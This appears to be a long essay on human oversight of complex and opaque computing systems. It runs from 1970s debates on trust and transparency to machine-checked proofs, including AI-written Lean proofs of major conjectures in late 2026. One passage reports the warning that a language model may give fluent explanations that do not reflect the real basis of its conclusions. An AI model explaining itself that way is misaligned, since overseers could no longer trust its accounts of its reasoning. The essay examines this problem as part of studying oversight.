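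Bad practice might be to blame if size isn't. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, said in a 1979 lecture that the source text completely defines a computer system. He wanted programmers to build more structure into it and keep an explicit record of every change. These practices would help with careless patches, but they would have done little for the bank clerk, whose difficulty was with the rules the code carried out. Rosenberg thought technical remedies mostly treated programs and left the wider system alone.

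Good practice is also limited because most of the things people want computers to do have no robust theory. A program that calculates income tax has to include every exemption legislators have added over the decades. Even a perfectly written program will be as hard to predict as the tax law.

Size makes the problem worse. If a program takes hundreds of people ten years to write, many of them will leave before it is finished, however well they work. Size alone doesn't cause people to lose understanding, but preventing that in a large program on a subject without a theory takes continual effort, and that effort is the easiest thing to cut under commercial pressure.

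### Reliance and trust

Rosenberg's central claim is that people who depend on a system they can't follow must either redo the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. Kemeny had pointed out that it makes no economic sense for a salaried employee to spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. People therefore accept the output and, as Rosenberg put it, cross a threshold "from reliance to unjustified trust".

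But they have more than those two choices. An auditor who wants to check 10,000 interest payments can pick 300 at random and recalculate them. If all 300 are right, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one payment in a hundred is wrong. Sampling takes a small fraction of the effort of checking every payment and requires no knowledge of the program. It could easily miss a single disastrous payment, so it suits work in which errors are small and independent.

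People also trust surgeons without understanding surgery. Rosenberg answered this kind of objection by saying that trust between people rests on shared experience and values. All people share some formative experiences, so one person has reason to expect another to know what they mean, but no such reason to expect this of a computer.

This account fits trust in a friend better than trust in a surgeon. A patient who has never met the surgeon relies on the surgeon's training, licence and past results, and on knowing that the hospital will have to answer for a disaster. People can collect much the same evidence about a machine. Researchers still can't fully explain how general anaesthetics work, but surgeons depend on them because doctors have a long record of using them and can watch the patient throughout.

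Weizenbaum would have had to accept part of this. In a passage from his 1976 book that his grandchild Natalie reproduces on a blog, he wrote that people always understand things at a certain level, and that ultimate understanding is impossible in practical affairs. An actuary uses mathematical tools without knowing their foundations. If trust required complete understanding, hardly any trust would be justified.

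Much of Rosenberg's argument still holds despite the comparison with surgeons. A patient can ask a surgeon for reasons, and other surgeons can judge them, but the user of a patchwork program may have nobody to ask. A record of success is also a reason to trust a system only in similar cases and only while the system stays much the same, and programmers may patch a program every week.

People also quickly trust programs that have given them no reason to. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it and treated it as a person. *The Limits of Computation* reports that another programmer later wrote a version only 250 lines long. Any programmer could understand the program completely, so the mistaken trust had nothing to do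 with size or complexity.

Rosenberg's claim is right for systems that people don't understand and can't check well in some other way. Thousands of employees independently check a payroll program every month when they look at their pay. Wiener's machine for fighting a nuclear war could never build up a record of such checks, so people would have to understand it before they used it or trust it without good grounds.

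## Donald Michie's view that machines must reason on a human scale

If people must understand some machines before they can safely depend on them, engineers could try to make those machines understandable. Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh, argued for this. He shared Weizenbaum's fear of systems that nobody can follow, but he blamed the habit of designing programs to get the most out of the hardware, and he thought the right kind of AI would solve the problem. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) warned that computers would become impossible to control unless they came to reason in ways people could follow.

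### Comprehension divided by complexity

Michie and Johnston's general argument is that technology increases people's comprehension and control of the world, but also fills the world with man-made things, so there is more to comprehend. They expressed this as a ratio of comprehension to complexity. Mastery rises and falls with the ratio, so people can lose mastery even if they understand more every year. If comprehension doubles while complexity triples, for example, the ratio falls by a third.

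Michie and Johnston thought industrial societies had passed the turning point sometime in the previous decade. Their evidence was the stagnant economy. A factory worker could produce far more in a day than thirty years earlier, yet people were not much better off, and more and more of them had jobs keeping track of what was going on. They concluded that administrative complexity was blocking production and trade.

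They gave no figures for either quantity. To find the turning point, it is enough to know which of the two is growing by the larger percentage, so they don't need a common unit. But the result depends on how each is measured. If a factory's control system grows from ten parts to twenty while its operators' comprehension triples, complexity measured by the number of parts has doubled, and the ratio of comprehension to complexity has risen. Measured by the number of pairs of parts that might interact, complexity has grown more than fourfold, from 45 to 190, and the ratio has fallen. Comprehension is no easier to measure. A test can show that one operator predicts the plant's behavior better than another, but not how many times better that operator understands it.

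The economic evidence is also weak. Steep rises in oil prices in 1973 and 1979 explain at least some of the stagnation. When machines allow fewer people to make the same goods, a larger share of workers will end up in offices even if office work is no harder than before.

Michie and Johnston also predicted that the machines of the 1990s would be unusable if designers did not change their approach. Designers mostly did not change it, though they added friendlier screens, which Michie and Johnston had already dismissed as insufficient. Yet far more people used computers in the 1990s than ever before. The ratio is a clear way to frame the question, but the book's argument depends on its examples.

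### A steel mill and a power station

In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed a highly automated mill for rolling hot steel into strip at IJmuiden, near Amsterdam. The managers expected output to rise, but it fell, and productivity dropped below that of plants with traditional controls. The managers called in consultants from the British Steel Corporation, who blamed the way the designers had connected the operators to the machinery. The operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the computer's programs, so they waited until something was clearly going wrong and stepped in too late. At times they were so unsure that they left the controls unattended. The new design also enclosed the path of the steel, so they could not see what they were rolling.

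The consultants wanted displays that would help operators understand the automation's decisions as well as the state of the steel, a demand similar to one the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. The case is good evidence that automation can make oversight worse. It is less clear how much of the loss occurred because operators didn't understand the programs, since the designers had also taken away their view of the steel, and adding a few windows might have recovered some of the output.

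The second accident was far more serious. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a small fault shut off a supply of cooling water at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let out radioactive water and steam. Between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The shift supervisor, Bill Zewe, recalled that just about every alarm on one panel had come on. A government inspector in the control room missed a sign that hydrogen had exploded because so much else was happening. A week passed before the owners could announce that a cold shutdown was in sight.

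President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident blamed "inappropriate operator action", which it attributed to confusion, for turning a manageable incident into a serious one. Its chairman, John Kemeny, had earlier remarked on how much information Dartmouth's computerised accounts produced. Michie and Johnston concluded that a system will tend to become unmanageable in a crisis unless its designers present information to suit human eyes and minds.

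That lesson is sound, but it is narrower than their thesis. The alarms did not reason, so they are not an example of a machine reasoning on the wrong scale. The operators also did not know that the relief valve was still open. A light on the panel went out when the valve lost the power that held it open, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. Fewer alarms and a direct reading of the valve's position would probably have helped them more than a computer that thought like a person.

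### A table that could not give reasons

The book's best example of a machine with inhuman reasoning is a chess program that Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented at a conference in Toronto in 1977. The program played the ending of king and queen against king and rook, in which the side with the queen can always force a win, apart from a few special positions. Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing the ending, so he had the computer work backwards through all of the roughly four million positions. It started from positions where the outcome was already settled, found the positions that led to them in one move, then the positions one move before those, and so on until every position had a best move. During a game, the program looked up the current position in the resulting table and played the move listed there.

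Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against the program. Their position was winning throughout, but after many attempts they still could not win. Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection. The program repeatedly separated them because the table showed that this would delay defeat longest. When the masters asked about the strategy, neither the program nor Thompson could give them one, because the table contained moves but no goals, dangers or plans.

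Michie and Johnston expected that as memory became cheap, engineers would be tempted to build such tables wherever a problem is hard to solve forwards but easy to solve in reverse. For example, a schoolchild who finds square roots difficult could square every likely number and look up the answers. A giant table of facts would at worst exasperate its users, but a table that lists an action for every situation could run a factory or an air-defence system. If it one day did the equivalent of separating its king and rook, its supervisors could not tell whether the move was brilliant or a malfunction.

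Thompson's own table was not dangerous in this way because the rules of chess are exact. An engineer can check each entry against the positions that follow from it, without needing a reason for the move. People could also learn from the table. The American grandmaster Walter Browne failed to beat it in 1978, studied the ending, and won a rematch. An air-defence table would depend on guesses about how an enemy behaves, and there are no exact rules to check those guesses against.

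### The human window

Michie and Johnston explained the masters' difficulty by comparing how much a program stores with how much it calculates. A program that looks up its answers in a table uses a lot of memory and does hardly any calculation. If someone asks the reason for an answer, it can only repeat the answer. They call such programs "shallow".

A program that searches exhaustively, which the book calls "deep", needs little memory. It works through the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on. It can give a complete record of how it reached its choice, but the record may run to a hundred million positions. The human window is the narrow band between the two kinds, where both the memory and the calculation are close to what a person can manage. A program inside it uses a modest stock of ideas and a few steps of reasoning, so a person can follow its reasons. A program's strength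 is a separate matter, because a weak program can be as hard to understand as a strong one.

To show how narrow the window is, the book estimates what the brain can do. Each figure could be out by about half.

| Human capacity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Information through any one channel, in or out | 30 bits per second |
| Information a person can store by the age of 50 | 10 billion bits |
| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
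| Items in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach a chunk in long-term memory | 2 seconds |
| Recall of successive elements of one chunk | 3 per second |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and thirty bits can pick out one portrait from a billion. These figures locate the deep side of the window fairly well. Someone who made a single discrimination for each of a hundred million positions would need 64 days without sleep to go through the record.

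By Simon's estimate that memorising an item takes eight seconds, a person could learn the table's four million entries in about a year of working day and night. Even after this absurd feat, the person would not know why any of the moves was good. The table's main defect is that it contains no ideas, and a smaller table would have the same defect.

Michie (1985) gives a later, clearer example in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan used a program to learn from 715 examples how to tell when the knight's side is about to lose in the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight. In 34 seconds the program produced a decision tree, a branching series of 84 questions about the position. The tree ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken months. But a chess master who looked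 at the tree could not understand it at all.

Although anyone can read 84 tests in a few minutes, the master could not group them under any familiar idea, much as the masters in de Groot's experiments could not make sense of randomly placed pieces. Whether a program falls inside the window must therefore depend on the concepts its user already has, as well as on memory and speed. A program that suits a plant's designer may therefore confuse the operators on the night shift.

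### Giving up performance for reasons

Michie and Johnston wanted designers to sacrifice some performance for transparency. They thought society could afford this because machines were getting cheaper and people weren't. They argued that the program itself had to represent its knowledge in concepts the user recognised, because a friendly screen would not make an incomprehensible program understandable. They compared adding one to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curve of the earth. Their preferred examples were expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program that worked from explicit rules and could show which ones had led to its advice. They even suggested that factory robots should speak to one another aloud so that a supervisor could listen.

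They did not ask this of every program. They accepted that a scheduling program could be a black box if it did better than the project director and did what the director wanted. But where a problem was so hard that people and machines had to solve it together, or where lives or the economy were at stake, they wanted decisions to be "not only scrutable but refutable". An officer warned of twenty Russian missiles, for example, had to be able to ask what the warning was based on. The example was topical because the American warning centre had issued three false alerts within eight months in 1979 and 1980, one of them after an operator fed in a tape meant for an exercise. They imagined that society might one day refuse to certify an impenetrable system on which large numbers of people depended, much as it had begun to object to cars that gave off poisonous fumes.

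Whether transparency is worth the sacrifice in accuracy depends on how many mistakes the explanations help people catch. Suppose an opaque program gets five cases in a hundred wrong and a transparent one gets ten wrong. If nobody can spot the opaque program's errors, the transparent one is better only if its users catch at least six of its ten errors and overrule no correct answers.

People do sometimes catch errors in a program's reasoning. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that examined a chest X-ray and ruled out Covid, partly because it gave a low probability to cloudy patches in the lungs. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out a patch in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. The explanation exposed the weak point in the program's reasoning, but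 only someone who could read the X-ray independently would have noticed it.

Refusing to use opaque programs has its own drawbacks. Michie and Johnston mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could not explain its diagnoses. Doctors kept using it only under pressure from their superiors, despite its "potentially life-saving power". Michie and Johnston sided with the doctors, though a patient might reasonably have preferred the accurate diagnosis.

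### Should machines copy human limits?

Michie and Johnston set out the main objection themselves and called it "technomorphic". In this view, machines and brains are good at different things, so the most efficient method for one will rarely suit the other. Nobody would limit a chess program to positions that Anatoly Karpov, then world champion, could keep in mind, or a weather program to equations a meteorologist can solve without paper. The technomorph asks, "Why should the programmer seek to copy their defects?" Vlaanderen (1994), in *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge*, made a similar point about tools by asking whether anyone calls a hammer an artificial fist.

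The authors conceded that the technomorph is right about how to get the most out of a machine, but replied that the machine's efficiency is not the only thing that matters when people have to work with the result. Vlaanderen agreed on this point, and wanted the machine's way of handling information to be compatible with its users' way, even if the two were quite different.

Making a program transparent seems to reduce its performance more on some problems than on others. Michie (1985) reported a case in which it apparently caused no loss. A program learned rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from 307 plants, then correctly diagnosed over 99 per cent of 376 new ones. The rules that a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, had worked out with the programmers got 83 per cent right. Jacobsen improved them to 93 per cent, then gave up and adopted the machine's rules for reference. Michie also thought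 that designers could make opaque trees readable by dividing them into smaller problems, as Simon recommended. His example was WILLARD, a program for forecasting severe thunderstorms. It had thirty modules with one rule in each, could explain its reasoning in full, and compared favourably with the national forecasting centre in several test cases.

Evidence from chess favours the technomorph's prediction that the best methods for a machine drift away from human ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers. Accuracy dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength.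 The study covers only this one network.

Weather forecasting is a difficult case for Michie and Johnston. They named its equations, along with Thompson's table, as something no user could follow. Yet forecasters rely on those equations every day and can check their forecasts against the next day's weather. Michie and Johnston's reply to the technomorph is most convincing for systems such as missile warning, where nobody can wait to see whether the machine was right.

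### Testing whether people have learned anything

In 1988 Michie proposed a way to grade learning programs by what people get out of them. A "weak" learner improves at its task as it receives more data. A "strong" one also states what it has learned in a form people can read. An "ultra-strong" one teaches people, who then perform better than they would after studying the same data by themselves. Baskar and colleagues point out that Michie did not say how to measure this. Later researchers compared two similar groups of people and wrote the benefit of the machine's explanation as

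E = τ(explained) − τ(unaided)

where each τ is a group's average score on new cases, one group having studied the machine's explanation and the other only the examples. A program can count as ultra-strong only if E is positive and too large to put down to chance. An explanation that merely looks clear does not pass.

Stephen Muggleton had designed a rule-learning language in Edinburgh in the 1980s. In December 2016, he and several colleagues ran a trial at the University of Osnabrück with 43 students who already knew some logic programming. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial as the first demonstration. The students had to work out a rule in an invented branch of chemistry. The rule was the relation "grandparent", with substances in place of people.

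Twenty-two of the students began with the examples alone. Thirteen of them tried to write down the rule, and the researchers left the one who succeeded out of the scores. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After they read the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the examples, their average rose to 5.24. The second group, also 21 students, saw Metagol's rules from the start and averaged 4.33. The fairest comparison is between 4.33 and 1.76, because neither group had practised on the questions beforehand.

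That is a large gain, but the students had to apply only four short rules, in a programming language they knew. The trial shows that some rules are easy to use even though they are hard to find. It does not show whether people could learn from the thousands of rules that a power station might need. Ai and colleagues report that in later trials with a game and a sorting method, explanations did harm when they took more effort to follow than the problem took to solve.

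Researchers had written the templates for those explanations by hand. Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could write them instead. They recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. Participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test, ideally one that would rule out half the possible faults. Forty people learned by themselves, 62 read explanations from the language models, and 42 read short ones written by experts. All then answered 15 questions about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list.

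The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three topics, even though AI judges had rated the models' explanations above the handmade templates from earlier trials. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those given the experts' explanations scored clearly higher on circuits than the others. The researchers looked for this pattern after their main analysis had found nothing, so the result needs to be replicated. The study used language models from early 2025, and newer ones might write better explanations. The safer conclusion is that AI ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether people will learn from it.

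Neural networks are further from Michie's standard than these rule-learning programs because they have no list of rules for people to read. *Learning to Play* classifies most modern machine learning as weak in his sense, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

The nearest thing to an ultra-strong trial of a neural network used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from the network's internal activity and found positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. With four players and no comparison group, practice may account for part of the improvement, and the same lessons might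 be useless to a weaker player. The grandmasters learned mostly from examples, which Michie had said is how experts usually train apprentices.

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can give reasons in fluent prose. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that ultra-strong learning should be the goal for machines that do science, but warns that a language model's persuasive explanation may not reflect the actual basis of its conclusion. Michie's test would not detect this, because it measures only the pupil's performance. A model could teach a pupil the textbook method for finding a faulty circuit but use a different method itself. The pupil would score higher without learning how the model works, though knowing more about circuits may well help the pupil catch more of the model's mistakes.

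## The view that oversight does not require understanding

On one view, people can safely use a machine whose reasoning they cannot follow, provided they have a reliable way to check what it produces. Ken Thompson, for example, could not give a reason for any move in his chess table, but an engineer could still check every entry.

This view is most plausible when answers are hard to find but easy to check, as in the letter puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column about mathematics and AI, gives the example of breaking a large number into its prime factors. Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, whether they came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess.

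Mathematics is the clearest test of this view because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a valid step, and a proved theorem stays true.

### A proof too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that if it contained any of them, a smaller map would also need five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five. The computer work took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

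The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, which means checking it from beginning to end. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the machine worked, as in an experiment. He argued that calling this a proof changed the meaning of the word.

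Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that included a genius called Simon. Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for the others to follow. They come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, though people had good evidence that computers were reliable.

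The philosopher Paul Humphreys later called this condition epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to people who cannot know all the steps that matter to its result. He was thinking mainly of computer simulations, but the definition also fits the computation in Appel and Haken's proof.

An opaque process can still be more reliable than one that people can read. In their proof of the four colour theorem, Appel and Haken worked out the list of arrangements largely by hand rather than by computer, in hundreds of pages of diagrams that people could check. In 1981 a German student, Ulrich Schmidt, went through about 40 per cent of this part and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired.

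In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof of the four color theorem that Coq, a general proof checker, could verify from start to finish. Readers no longer had to trust a program written only for this theorem.

### How a proof checker works

Lean, the proof checker used for most recent AI-written proofs, has a small core called the kernel, which contains a few rules for deriving one statement from others. Everything else, including any AI that searches for a proof, is outside the kernel. The search can use any method, because the kernel rejects the result if a single step breaks a rule.

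Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean's notation it reads:

```
∀ a b : Nat, (∃ k, a = 2*k) → (∃ m, b = 2*m) → ∃ n, a + b = 2*n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a and b, if a is twice some number k and b is twice some number m, then a + b is twice some number n. A proof has to supply n. Suppose it offers n = k + m. Two steps then lead from a + b to 2(k + m):

1. The assumptions allow the proof to replace a with 2k and b with 2m, so a + b becomes 2k + 2m.
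2. The distributive law, which Lean's library already contains, turns 2k + 2m into 2(k + m).

The kernel accepts this proof. If the proof had used n = k × m instead, it would have had to show that 2k + 2m equals 2km, which is false when k and m are both 1. No sequence of permitted steps proves that equation, so the kernel would reject the attempt however persuasive the accompanying explanation was.

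Someone who trusts the kernel can skip both steps and read only the statement, but has to read it carefully. If its author had left out the 2s, the statement would be that when a and b each equal some number, a + b also equals some number. Lean would accept a proof of that too, although it has nothing to do with even numbers.

The largest test so far of how little a reader has to trust came on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper explaining it. At ten seconds a line, reading the code would take more than twenty years of forty-hour weeks.

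The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, using four criteria. The formal statement had to be the right one, and the code had to compile, prove exactly that statement, and pass several checkers. Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independently written kernel nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

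The separate kernels address much of Tymoczko's worry about trusting one machine. A fault in one kernel could cause it to accept an invalid proof, but several teams writing in different programming languages are unlikely to make the same mistake.

### What Lean checked in four other proofs

Four more AI-written proofs followed within days and together settled three questions. The scope of Lean's check differed slightly between questions.

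Two of the proofs settled the same question, known as VP versus VNP. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, both combine one product for every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column. A table with twenty rows and columns has about 2.4 billion billion such products. A shortcut gives the determinant of that table in only a few thousand operations. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

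Anthropic and then OpenAI proved the conjecture on 23 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives their bounds. In Anthropic's version, the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n-by-n table is at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any fixed power n^k can be written as 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n whatever k is. So no fixed power of n is enough.

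Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic published 70 pages of prose and about 73,000 lines of Lean, with a notice that no mathematician had yet checked the proof. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts OpenAI's Lean version at 440,000 lines. Lean verified the derivations, but as 新智元 points out, people must judge whether the formal definitions match Valiant's.

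The following day OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough edges. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the two numbers would always be enough, and OpenAI proved that none is.

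Huiberts had not looked at the proof when she wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." She could not have looked at the smallest shape in the proof anyway, because its dimension, according to an AI's figure that she passes on, is a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros. Writing out that number at ten digits a second would take over thirty billion years.

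Lean checked that such shapes exist, but not what their existence means for the simplex method. Companies use this method to solve planning problems, and its textbook version moves from corner to corner of a polytope. Huiberts, who works on optimisation, explains that real programs use tricks the textbook version leaves out. One is to shift the constraints slightly, and she and others had already shown that versions with such shifts run in polynomial time. The proof is correct, but it would be a mistake to read the theorem as bad news about planning software.

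OpenAI's remaining result concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about n³. OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4, where many researchers had expected 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, compared the Lean statement with the paper and found that they differ. The Lean statement covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, and it gives the exponent as exactly 9/4 over every field (roughly, every number system that allows division). The paper also covers methods that divide, and it states that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions.

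The difference is small, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. But a reader who saw only the words "formalised in Lean" would not know the difference existed. In early December, Go Check Yourself rebuilt the 592 modules of the Lean proof for *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), and two different kernels accepted them.

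### What mathematicians understand of these proofs

Experts quickly grasped the outlines of the VP versus VNP proofs. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a page of posts by the theorists Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch, includes a sketch that Fortnow wrote within a day or so of the proofs. Anthropic's argument has two cases. One relies on the rank of a table, a standard measure of how much independent information the table contains. The other uses diagonalisation, a way of building an object that differs from every item on a list, which Fortnow had surveyed in 2000.

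The details are taking longer to understand. Aaronson introduced his own sketch with "From what little I understand so far". In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that it might take years to understand the solutions, but that he now assumes any proof direct from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. That comes close to "Simon says", though he has better grounds than the Martians had, because the companies had repeatedly backed their results with Lean proofs.

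His rule is riskier for results without a Lean version. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three unformalised algebraic geometry papers because of a sign error.

Mathematicians have made the most progress with the faster matrix multiplication method, which OpenAI released in early October, seven weeks before proving that no method could beat it. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) lists ten papers that had extended or simplified the method by late November. OpenAI's argument proved that methods this fast exist but did not construct one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) did so by the end of October. Its construction recovers c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, using slightly longer inputs, and repeats this step to bring the exponent as close to 9/4 as desired. The method is useless in practice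 because it saves work only on unimaginably large matrices, but a specialist can understand why it works.

The November proof that 9/4 is the limit is 111 pages long and depends on other new papers, so it will probably take longer to understand. Zhou has already built a wider theory on it, which also implies VP ≠ VNP.

A simpler proof is evidence of human understanding only if people did the simplifying, and by late 2026 they often had help from AI. Aaronson remarks that the use of AI in a new paper was no longer surprising. In one case he describes, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that AI had generated the main ideas of their fast method for connecting all the points of a network using links of the least total length. The researchers carefully verified the argument and then simplified it.

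Some specialists doubt that they need to read the proofs. In a dialogue on the blog, based on a real dinner conversation, Fortnow says he can't get excited about reading them. He says people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for new theorems, and they can now ask an AI to adapt the old proof instead. Gasarch replies that he reads for his own enlightenment.

Reading a proof can also turn up things that checking it does not. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but somebody has to recognise that the step answers another question. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians noticed a second major result that OpenAI had overlooked in the matrix paper, a lower bound on the number of logic gates a circuit needs to decide whether all the items in a list are different.

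### Stating what was meant

A person using a proof checker needs to understand a theorem's statement rather than its proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, this reduces what they must understand from 17 million lines to about twenty. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through those lines clause by clause. The release also includes theorems about relatives of Riemann's function, for which Alpöge had to supply new statements. Two of these statements include the condition that one number is strictly greater than another. Weakening it to "greater than or equal to" would admit known exceptions and make the statements false.

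A mistake of that kind would have come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. The even-number theorem without its 2s is true and easy to prove, and every kernel would accept the proof, so only a reader who knew what the author meant would notice the mistake.

Mathematicians can usually agree on what they mean, but hardly any ordinary software has a complete statement of what it should do. To prove its refund code correct, the shop from the earlier examples might specify that the customer must get back exactly the price paid. The code could meet that requirement in every case and still delete the delivery address for the rest of the order, because nobody thought to specify that the address must be kept. A full statement would have to cover discounts, currencies, taxes and every other routine that reads the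 same records, and it might be as long and as hard to understand as the program.

Most developers rely on tests instead, and tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Testing every input is rarely possible. A routine that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Whoever writes a test also has to know the right answer in advance, so the test can contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

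### Proofs of programs

In the 1970s many computer scientists hoped that programmers would soon prove their programs correct. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against this hope in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They said that a proof alone does not make mathematicians believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, look for simpler versions and use the theorem in their own work. If the theorem survives this for long enough, people come to trust it. In their view, proofs that programs are correct don't go through this process, because they are long, shallow and dull. Programs also change constantly, and each change requires a new proof.

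Machine checking is a good reply to the part of this argument about errors. A kernel can recheck a proof after every change, and its checks do not become less thorough with repetition. One story used in the argument supports this reply. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the mistake in the other's. A third group's proof eventually supported the American result. Formal versions of the first two proofs would probably have exposed the faulty step.

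The social process continues, though some of it has moved. Within a day of Alpöge's release, people were comparing statements, running one another's checkers and publishing the results. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, gives a more playful example in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026). OpenAI had disproved a famous conjecture about four-dimensional shapes in two ways, only one of which had a Lean proof. The other used a method that Morrison had helped to invent. Because it had no Lean proof yet, Morrison wrote, "maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison started writing one and invited readers to set their AIs to work on it.

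De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had also considered automatic verification, imagining a programmer whose computer prints "VERIFIED". The programmer would then know that the program matches its specification, but not whether it is safe or dependable, or what it will do in conditions the specification left out. Proof checkers have not resolved this objection, because they check whether a proof is correct, and the objection is about whether the specification is adequate.

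When the statement of requirements is good, the benefits can be large. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and its main requirement, that the translation behave as the original does, is unusually clear. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports that feeding randomly generated programs to widely used compilers exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The researchers also spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. They found no wrong translations in the parts the proof covered, but some errors in the parts it left out. The shop has no such clear requirement to give a proof checker, and may not work out what its refund code should do until a customer complains.

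## Whether better tools are spent on more complexity

Layered designs, readable programs and proof checkers can all help people oversee more complexity. But if people respond by taking on even more complexity, their oversight will still fall short.

### Ambition that grows with the machine

In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra recalled that early programmers spent much of their effort fitting programs into slow machines with little memory. Many expected programming to stop being a problem once the machines improved. Computers then became more than a thousand times as powerful, and by 1968 experts were openly discussing a "software crisis".

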